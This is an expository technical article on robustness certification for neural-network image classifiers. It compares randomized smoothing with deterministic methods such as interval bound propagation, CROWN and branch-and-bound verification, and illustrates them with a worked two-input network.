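# Randomized smoothing compared with deterministic certification of neural networks

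## What a robustness certificate is and how certifiers are scored

Robustness certification is the study of how to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In nearly all of this research, the classifier is a neural network and the inputs are photographs or scans of handwritten digits. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the early 2010s, when two groups independently found that an attacker can change a trained network's answer with an adjustment too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the adjustment an adversarial perturbation and the adjusted input an adversarial example.

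The first responses were empirical defences. The most successful, adversarial training, attacks the network during training and adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data. But a failed attack proves very little, because the attack may just be weak. Many defences that looked strong on publication later failed against better attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, cite this history as the motive for seeking formal guarantees, which hold against attacks that nobody has yet invented.

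Two families of methods supply such guarantees. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and derives a guarantee from how strongly the predictions favor one class. Deterministic methods compute a guarantee from the network's weights without sampling. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture, but sampling leaves a small chance of a false certificate and increases the computation needed for every prediction. Deterministic methods avoid this chance of error, but they can usefully certify fewer kinds of networks.

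### What a certificate covers

Proofs about "small" changes to an input commonly measure size with one of two norms. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. All the inputs within distance r of an input x form a norm ball of radius r. For a picture with two pixels, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. Within an L2 ball, an attacker can change one pixel by as much as r or thousands of pixels by much less, whereas within an L-infinity ball they can change every pixel by up to r at once.

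A certificate at x with radius r is a proof that the classifier returns the same class for every input within distance r of x. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows every weight in the network. The certified radius at x is the largest r for which a method can supply the proof. It is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, which predicts by the sign of w·x + b, that distance is exactly |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Deep networks have no such formula, so certification methods are needed to bound the distance.

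A certificate guarantees that a network's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a truck, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball, as Brau and colleagues stress. Robustness also differs from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier with tiny margins is trivial to certify but easy to fool.

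A norm ball does not include every change a person would consider harmless. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values and usually puts the image far outside any ball that researchers certify. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) treats rotations, brightness shifts and similar transformations as a separate problem with its own certificates.

### A network small enough to check by hand

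The following network takes two numbers and returns one:

f(x1, x2) = 2.5 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2)

It has two hidden neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. The classifier predicts "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" when it is below. At the input (0, 0), both neurons output 0, so f = 2.5 and the prediction is positive.

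The nearest point to the origin where f changes sign is (1.25, 0), so the true L2 distance is 1.25. The two maxima add up to the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, where 2·x1 is the total when both neurons are active. So f reaches zero only where one of the last three expressions reaches 2.5. The condition 2·x1 = 2.5 holds on the vertical line x1 = 1.25, whose nearest point to the origin is (1.25, 0). The other two conditions hold on diagonal lines at distance 2.5/√2, about 1.77, from the origin.

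The L-infinity distance is also 1.25, because all three expressions stay below 2.5 as long as both coordinates move by less than 1.25. Any correct method must return a radius of at most 1.25 at this input. The gap between that radius and 1.25 is a fair first measure of how conservative the method is.

### Soundness and completeness

Li, Xie and Li (2020) state certification as a minimisation problem in their survey *SoK*. The quantity to minimise over the ball is the classifier's score for the right class minus its score for a rival class. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. In the two-input example, this difference is f itself. Its minimum over the L2 ball of radius 1 around the origin is 0.5, at (1, 0), so the prediction is robust there. Over the ball of radius 1.5 the minimum is −0.5, so no certificate can exist at that radius.

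A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball (no false positives), and complete if it refuses to certify only when such an example exists (no false negatives). A procedure that finds the exact minimum is both sound and complete. One that finds a lower bound on the minimum is sound but usually incomplete. If it returned −0.3 for the ball of radius 1 in the example, it would issue no certificate, although the true minimum is 0.5.

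A program that never certifies anything is sound, so Li also judges certifiers by their tightness, meaning how often they certify inputs that are in fact robust. Tighter certification takes more time. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case, which is why incomplete methods are useful.

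The vocabulary varies between papers. Brau and colleagues use "verifier" for a program that checks a given radius, and "certifiable" for a model that comes with a program that returns a radius. The difference is mostly one of convenience, because anyone with a verifier can use binary search to look for the largest radius that passes.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A certificate covers a single input, so researchers score a method by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that the method both labels correctly and certifies at a fixed radius. Some papers, including *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), call this certified robust accuracy, or CRA. The label must be correct because a classifier that gave every image the same answer would have an infinite certified radius everywhere but would be useless.

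Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example in the ball. It is usually infeasible to compute exactly for all but small networks, but it can be bounded from above and below. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed one may have missed an adversarial example, so some fragile images are counted as robust. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, because a certified image is certainly robust, while an uncertified one may be robust too.

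The bracket can be very narrow or so wide that it is almost uninformative. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, includes an example of each for MNIST digits with L-infinity perturbations up to 0.1. A network trained to be easy to certify had a certified accuracy of 98.26% and an accuracy under attack of 98.27%, which leaves one of the 10,000 test images undecided. An adversarially trained network had a slightly higher accuracy under attack, 98.97%, but its certified accuracy was about zero. That figure is extrapolated from the first ten test images, on each of which the certifier reached its 1,000-second time limit. The second network is probably robust on most digits, since Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers confirm high robustness for adversarially trained networks small enough to check. But the two numbers alone are consistent with any robust accuracy between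 0 and 98.97%.

In randomized smoothing, certified accuracy measures the smoothed classifier, which returns the network's majority vote under noise, not the network itself. Because each certificate is based on samples, Cohen and colleagues call this measure "approximate" certified accuracy. They set the permitted error α to 0.001, so each run of the certifier had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. Over 10,000 images, this allows at most ten false certificates on average. They also showed how to convert the approximate figure into a strict high-probability bound, and found the difference negligible when α is small.

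### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

Writers describe smoothing's guarantee as probabilistic, and the same word names a quite different property, so the two are easy to mix up.

For smoothing, Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise the procedure draws, if it returns a class and a radius R, the smoothed classifier predicts that class for every perturbation shorter than R. The randomness comes only from the procedure's noise samples, not from the attacker's perturbation. The procedure uses these samples to estimate how often the network returns the top class under noise, and an unlucky sample can make the estimate too high. When α is 0.001, the estimate is good in at least 999 runs out of 1,000, and in those runs the certificate covers the whole ball, as a deterministic one would.

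"Probabilistic robustness" in the other sense does not require the prediction to hold for every perturbation in the ball. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as the probability that a random perturbation, drawn from a stated distribution inside the ball, leaves the prediction unchanged. *PRBench* (2025) uses nearly the same definition but counts correct predictions instead of unchanged ones. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

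The example network shows how much the two ideas differ. If a perturbation is drawn uniformly from the disc of radius 1.5 around the origin, the prediction flips only when x1 exceeds 1.25, which happens about 4% of the time. The network is therefore about 96% robust in the second sense at radius 1.5. But an attacker can choose (1.5, 0) every time and always succeed, so any certificate for that radius would be false, whether deterministic or high-probability.

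The second notion is useful where inputs vary by accident. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where the perturbations are noise from imperfect machines rather than attacks. A network that withstands every perturbation on 80% of patients, but often misclassifies the other 20% under ordinary noise, may serve the hospital worse than one that withstands 95% of random noise overall. However, this notion offers no protection against an attacker who searches for the perturbations that fool the network.

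Wang and colleagues also tested whether smoothing improves robustness in the second sense, average performance under random noise. Their smoothed classifiers usually scored slightly worse on this measure, but they stood up better to adversarial attack. Zhao makes the same distinction and classes smoothing with the methods that look for the largest radius free of adversarial examples. If a certificate holds at radius r, though, any random perturbation confined to that ball is harmless with probability 1.

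### Benchmarks and radii

Most published results use four image datasets. MNIST has small greyscale scans of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually feed its images to the network at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values per image. Certification gets harder along this list, partly because there are more classes and partly because telling them apart requires larger networks.

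Papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, work on 1-Lipschitz networks mostly uses the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), while work on smoothing tends to use 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet the usual L2 radii are 0.5 and 1.0, and sometimes larger. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

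For L-infinity perturbations, the standard radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, which let the attacker change every value in the image by up to two or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Researchers use 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, whose nearly black-and-white digits tolerate much larger changes. A certified accuracy is meaningful only with its norm and radius, so a figure at L2 radius 0.25 is not directly comparable to one at L2 radius 36/255.

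The table lists the four methods, largely following the classification by Li and colleagues. The third column gives the norm for which each method produces its best certificates. Bound propagation, for example, also handles L2 balls, but more loosely.

| Method | What it needs from the network | Norm it suits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Only its predicted classes on noisy copies of the input; in practice, training on noisy images | L2 | High-probability, for the smoothed classifier; incomplete |
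| Bound propagation | All weights and layer operations; usually certified training as well | L-infinity | Deterministic; incomplete |
| Complete verifiers | All weights, a modest size and, in most tools, ReLU neurons | L-infinity | Deterministic; complete, given enough time |
| 1-Lipschitz networks | Layers built so that they never increase the distance between two inputs | L2 | Deterministic; incomplete |

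## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier g, built from the original network f, called the base classifier. For an input x, g returns the class that f predicts most often among copies of x with added Gaussian noise. The noise is independent for each pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses one σ for all inputs.

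In the vote at x, pA is the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the winning class, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up.

When an attacker moves x a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it and mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can change only slightly. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of L2 length 0.1 cannot change any class's share of the vote by more than 8 percentage points, regardless of f or the number of pixels in the image.

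### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into an exact radius. Their formula uses Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The theorem is that g returns the same class for every perturbation whose L2 length is below

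R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The result still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. Since the runner-up can never have more than the votes the winner did not get, 1 − pA is always a valid upper bound on pB. Substituting it gives the simpler formula that most work uses:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

This version gives a positive radius only when the winner has more than half of the votes, and that radius can be much smaller than the one from the full formula. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the simple one 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues found that the difference is usually small in practice, because the remaining votes tend to go to a single class.

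Two earlier analyses of the same construction, one based on differential privacy and one on information theory, had proved smaller radii. The new radius cannot be improved without knowing more about f. Cohen and colleagues showed this by constructing, for any perturbation longer than R, a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its prediction.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

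The proof is easiest with two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, the worst case is the classifier f that assigns the winning class to a share pA of the noisy copies of x but to as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible.

The opponent must assign the winning class a region of input space that has probability pA under the noise around x. The best points to include are common under that noise but rare under the noise around x + δ. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the second density to the first depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The opponent therefore starts with the points farthest back, on the side away from δ, and works forward until the region has probability pA. The resulting region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which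 identifies the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

The flat boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by the length of δ, and the winner's share drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. The share stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), and that is the certified radius. Every other base classifier with the same pA does at least as well. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) draws out the consequence that any two functions with the same smoothed value at x share the same worst-case bound. One can also read the theorem as a limit on how fast the vote can change as the input moves, which links smoothing to Lipschitz methods.

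Because the theorem assumes the worst case, the certified radius can be smaller than the true one, by an amount that depends on the network. For a two-class linear classifier the two are equal, because g and f are the same function and the theorem returns the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers the gap can be infinite. Suppose f takes a single number and answers "negative" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "positive" everywhere else, with σ = 1. At 0, about 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so g answers "positive" with a certified radius of only 0.1. But no input has more than 46% of its noisy copies inside the interval, so g answers "positive" everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

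Cohen and colleagues tested how tight the certified radius is by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using images that it had classified correctly and certified at some radius R. They found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so for about half of the images the true radius is at most twice the certified one. For the rest, either the true radius is more than twice the certified one or the attack was too weak to find a closer adversarial example.

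### CERTIFY

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, since that would mean integrating the network's decisions over every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
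3. From that count, compute a number that lies below the true pA with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
4. If this lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new samples because the class with the most votes in the first batch probably got some of them by luck, so counting those votes again would overstate its share. If the first step guesses the wrong class, that class has less than half of the true vote, so the lower bound nearly always falls below one half and the procedure abstains rather than certifying the wrong class.

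For the third step, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If k of the n copies voted for the guessed class, the bound is the smallest value of pA at which a count of k or more would have a probability of at least α. For any smaller pA, that probability would be below α, here one in a thousand. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) still uses two batches and the same bound when it applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints that software uses to recognise near-identical images.

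### The example network

In the two-input network from the previous section, f is 2.5 at the origin, and the nearest input with a different prediction is (1.25, 0). The "negative" region is mostly the half-plane where x1 exceeds 1.25. With σ = 0.5, the edge of that half-plane is 2.5 standard deviations from the origin, so noise carries the input across it with probability 0.0062. Two wedges beyond the diagonal boundaries add a little under 0.0002. Therefore pA is about 0.9936, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.49, and the exact radius from the theorem is 1.245.

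The smoothed classifier's boundary passes through about (1.248, 0), slightly nearer than f's because of the wedges. The certified radius falls only 0.003 short of this boundary because the negative region is almost the half-space that the worst-case argument assumes. At (1, 0), the theorem guarantees "positive" at least 68.8% of the vote, and the actual share is 69.0%.

Sampling reduces the certified radius more than the theorem does. In a typical run of CERTIFY, the classifier labels about 99,360 of the 100,000 noisy copies "positive". The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on pA is then 0.9928, and the certified radius is 1.22. With only 1,000 samples, the radius would be about 1.05.

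### The ceiling that sampling sets

A unanimous vote is the best result CERTIFY can get, but it does not prove that pA is 1, because a classifier that errs on one noisy copy in 50,000 would still produce 100,000 unanimous votes about 14% of the time. The lower bound on pA after n unanimous votes is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so no input can receive a certified radius above 3.81σ, however robust the smoothed classifier is there. Collecting more samples raises this limit very slowly.

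This ceiling limits the example network's certified radius at σ = 0.25. The boundary is then five standard deviations from the origin, pA differs from 1 by less than one part in a million, and the theorem would give a radius of 1.25. The vote in CERTIFY will most likely be unanimous, and the algorithm will return 0.95. At σ = 1 the ceiling has no effect, but the noise often reaches the diagonal boundaries, so the vote falls to 87% and the certified radius to about 1.10. The middle of the three noise levels gives the largest radius.

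In plots of certified accuracy, the curve declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the ceiling. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, traced part of the problem to the Clopper–Pearson bound. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the bound's error rate cannot be exactly α for every pA. For most values of pA the rate is below α, which makes the bound looser than necessary. He removed this slack by adding a random draw that interpolates between neighbouring counts. The resulting bound keeps the same guaranteed error rate and gives strictly stronger certificates, with the largest gain where pA is close to 1.

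### Choosing σ

The radius is σ multiplied by a function of pA, so it grows with the noise level if pA stays fixed. But more noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers pA and reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Cohen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network for each noise level. The table gives the certified accuracy of each smoothed classifier in percent, next to the ceiling for 100,000 samples. The figure at radius 0 is the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

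| σ | Largest possible radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

No single σ is best at every radius. Certifying predictions at radius 1.0 requires a model with an ordinary accuracy of 66% or less, compared with 83% for the least noisy model. The ceiling on certified radius can also be used to check published numbers. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 for the model with σ = 0.50, which could not have certified anything beyond 1.91. In their detailed results, that figure is for σ = 1.00.

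Larger images ease the trade-off somewhat. A photograph at 224 by 224 pixels stays recognisable under noise that would obscure it at 56 by 56, so a designer can use a larger σ.

### PREDICT

A deployed smoothed classifier often needs to return only a class, without a radius. A separate procedure, PREDICT, does this with much less computation than certification. It runs f on n noisy copies of the input, takes the two classes with the most votes, and tests whether the gap between them could plausibly arise if both were equally likely. If the test rejects equal likelihood at level α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns the class that g would return. When only two classes get votes, n is 100 and α is 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes to be returned.

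On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy fell only from 69% with 10,000 samples to 65% with 100, because most of the abstentions were on images that g misclassified.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions, though. The certificate ensures that g's answer stays the same inside the radius, but near the edge the vote may be almost even, and PREDICT estimates the vote from a sample. In the example network, the point (1.2, 0) lies inside the certified radius of 1.22. About 54% of the noisy copies there vote "positive", so g's answer is unchanged, but PREDICT with 100 samples abstains more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a large lead. By the worst-case formula, "positive" is guaranteed at least 75% of the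 vote only out to a distance of about 0.89. With 75% of the vote, 100 samples are nearly always enough for PREDICT to return an answer.

### What the certificate attaches to

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g and proves nothing about the base network f. In the one-dimensional example above, f classifies 0 as negative, while g classifies it as positive with a certificate. An operator who certifies an image with CERTIFY and then runs f once on the clean image therefore has no guarantee about that prediction. To use the certificate, the operator must deploy the majority vote, which requires running the network many times for each prediction.

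The method uses only the classes that the base classifier f returns, so f can be a black box behind a remote interface. The theorem also holds when f is random.

The theorem holds even for a badly chosen f, but the radii may then be useless. An ordinary network is not trained on heavily noisy images, and its predictions on them are erratic. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply for a network trained only on clean images, and describes this as a practical limit on a method that is model-agnostic in theory. The usual remedy, which Cohen and colleagues adopted, is to add noise with the same σ to the training images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) calls this the most intuitive way to train, since the certificate depends on how accurate the base classifier is on noisy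 inputs. A later alternative keeps the network unchanged and first cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. At each training step, they searched for a perturbation that misleads the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. At an L2 radius of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from Cohen and colleagues' 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10, and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Adding unlabelled images to the training data raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 63%. Attacking the base classifier during training, as ordinary adversarial training does, gave noticeably lower certified accuracies. Salman and colleagues certified the finished classifier with the unchanged CERTIFY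 algorithm, so the guarantee does not depend on the adversarial training.

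## How bound propagation and complete verifiers certify a prediction

Bound propagation and complete verification use a network's weights, whereas randomized smoothing uses only the classes the network returns. Certificates from the first two methods apply to the network itself, so an operator can run it once per prediction and keep the guarantee.

Both solve the minimisation problem from the first section. For an input x0 and an L-infinity radius ε, the quantity to find is

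min s_y(x) − s_i(x), over all x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε,

where s_y is the score of the predicted class and s_i that of a rival. A ten-class network poses nine such problems per image, and in each one the verifier can treat the difference between the two scores as a network f with a single output.

The two-input example network, f(x1, x2) = 2.5 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2), already has this form. The L-infinity ball of radius 1 around the origin is the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The minimum of f on this square is 0.5, along the edge x1 = 1, so the prediction at the origin is robust within radius 1.

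### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

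where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the two ends of the old range to the two ends of the new one. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1. Each hidden neuron adds or subtracts them, so its input has half-width 2 and ranges from −2 to 2. After ReLU the range is 0 to 2. The output f is 2.5 minus two such values, so IBP bounds f between −1.5 and 2.5. The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the prediction.

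For f to equal −1.5, both hidden neurons would have to output 2 for the same input. That requires x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, so x1 = 2, which is outside the square. The ranges don't show how neurons vary together, and the resulting error grows with network depth.

Gowal and colleagues removed part of this error by merging the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer. Suppose the scores are h + 1 and h, where the hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting their separate ranges gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, although the margin is always 1. When the subtraction is part of the last layer, h cancels before the bounds are computed. Gowal and colleagues found that this gave a small but consistent improvement.

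### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, bounds the output by linear functions of the input instead of by constants. A neuron whose input z stays above zero throughout the ball acts as the identity, and one whose input stays below zero outputs 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, needs an approximation. CROWN places it between two lines:

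αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The algorithm then works backward from the output:

1. Compute l and u for every hidden neuron, by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output.
2. Write f as a linear function of the last hidden layer. Replace each unstable neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is negative and with its lower line if the coefficient is positive, so that the result can only be smaller than f.
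3. Express that layer in terms of the one before it and repeat, until f(x) ≥ a·x + c for some vector a and constant c.
4. Take the smallest value of the linear function on the ball, which is a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

For an L2 ball, the last step uses the Euclidean length of a instead.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both neurons have coefficient −1 in f, so CROWN uses the upper line for both:

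f ≥ 2.5 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1.

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The smallest value on the square is −0.5, at x1 = 1. This is closer to the true minimum of 0.5, but it is still negative, so it does not certify the prediction.

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Their certified radii were up to 26% larger than those of an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope. For a network of more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN computed a radius in about a minute on one processor core.

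*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) chose the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound itself, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time without risking a false certificate. Earlier verifiers had often used linear programming, which imposes both lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line. Given the same ranges l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But α-CROWN can give a better bound because it can also tighten the ranges as it goes, whereas the linear program keeps them fixed.

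In the example, neither method improves on −0.5, because the bound depends only on the upper lines.

### Branch and bound

An unstable neuron is exactly linear on each side of zero. Branch and bound uses this by splitting the ball into the part where a neuron's input is negative and the part where it is not, then bounding f on each part. The smallest of these bounds is valid for the whole ball. If it is negative, the verifier splits the failing parts again on another neuron. The search ends when every part has a positive bound or when the verifier finds an adversarial example.

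In the example, suppose the verifier splits first on the sign of x1 + x2.

- Where x1 + x2 is negative, the first neuron outputs 0. The linear bound is f ≥ 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2, which is at least 0.5 on the square, so this part needs no further split.
- Where x1 + x2 is zero or more, the linear bound is f ≥ 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). The verifier splits this part on the sign of x1 − x2.
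  - If x1 − x2 is also zero or more, both neurons are active and f = 2.5 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.5.
  - If x1 − x2 is negative, f = 2.5 − x1 − x2, which is again at least 0.5.

The three remaining parts cover the whole square, so f is at least 0.5 everywhere and the prediction is robust. The same calculations at a general radius ε give the largest radius each method can certify. The true distance to the decision boundary is 1.25.

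| Method | Lower bound on f at radius ε | At ε = 1 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Linear bounds with two splits | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Splitting would not improve the interval bound here. Even where both neurons are active, each still ranges from 0 to 2, so the bound remains −1.5.

Splitting also creates a difficulty for linear bounds, because each part is only a piece of the ball but CROWN's last step minimises over the whole ball. For example, the minimum of 2·x1 + x2 is −1 on the part where x1 + x2 is zero or more, but −3 over the whole square.

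*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with a Lagrange multiplier, which turns a constraint into a term of the function to minimise. For a split on z ≥ 0, β-CROWN subtracts βz from the linear bound, where β is zero or more. Where the constraint holds, βz is never negative, so subtracting it never raises the function and the bound stays valid. With z = x1 + x2 and β = 1, the function 2·x1 + x2 becomes x1, and its minimum over the whole square is −1, the exact answer. β-CROWN does this for every split neuron during the backward pass and optimises all the multipliers by gradient ascent. The computation runs in parallel on graphics processors, and branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programming.

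The split constraints also matter for completeness. Suppose the example network had a third hidden neuron with input x1. No input makes the third neuron active and the other two inactive, because the other two neurons' inputs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, add up to 2·x1. A verifier that ignored the constraints could compute a negative bound for this empty part and have no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that some earlier work had overlooked this problem. Their verifier rules out such cases with a linear program, which it calls only when necessary.

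The order of the splits does not affect correctness, but it can greatly change the running time. A common rule is to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and pick the best. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds, and with integer programming for small networks. It won the annual competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

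### Why complete verification is hard

According to Zhang and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, who published the Reluplex verifier in 2017, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

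Checking is easy because fixing each neuron's state as active or inactive makes the network linear. Given the right states, solving a linear program finds an adversarial example in polynomial time.

Finding the right states is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Each variable gets an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 1 − x stands for "not x", so the inputs fill an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5. For each clause, the network adds the three values to get t and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − t), which equals 1 if t is at least 1 and is smaller otherwise. For each variable, it computes max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x), which equals 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. No term can exceed 1, so their sum reaches the number of terms only if the puzzle has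 a solution. If reaching that total changes the predicted class, a fast complete verifier could quickly solve every such puzzle.

Branch and bound may have to examine 2ⁿ parts if n neurons are unstable. The example network has four combinations of states and needed three parts, but an image classifier may have thousands of unstable neurons. A larger radius widens the ranges and makes more neurons unstable. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex could take several hours to find the exact robustness of one input for a network with 300 neurons.

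### What a timeout means

In practice, a complete verifier has a time limit for each image and may reach it before finding a proof or an adversarial example. Researchers count such images as not certified, so certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit and the hardware.

Time limits have little effect on the reported results for networks trained to be easy to verify. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image and counted an image as attackable if neither that solver nor a linear program settled it. For one small MNIST network, 58 of the 10,000 test images remained unsettled at radius 0.3, so the reported error rate was at most 0.58 percentage points too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports the effect of cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100. The best available trade-offs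 between ordinary and certified accuracy did not change, and the verification time for one training method fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

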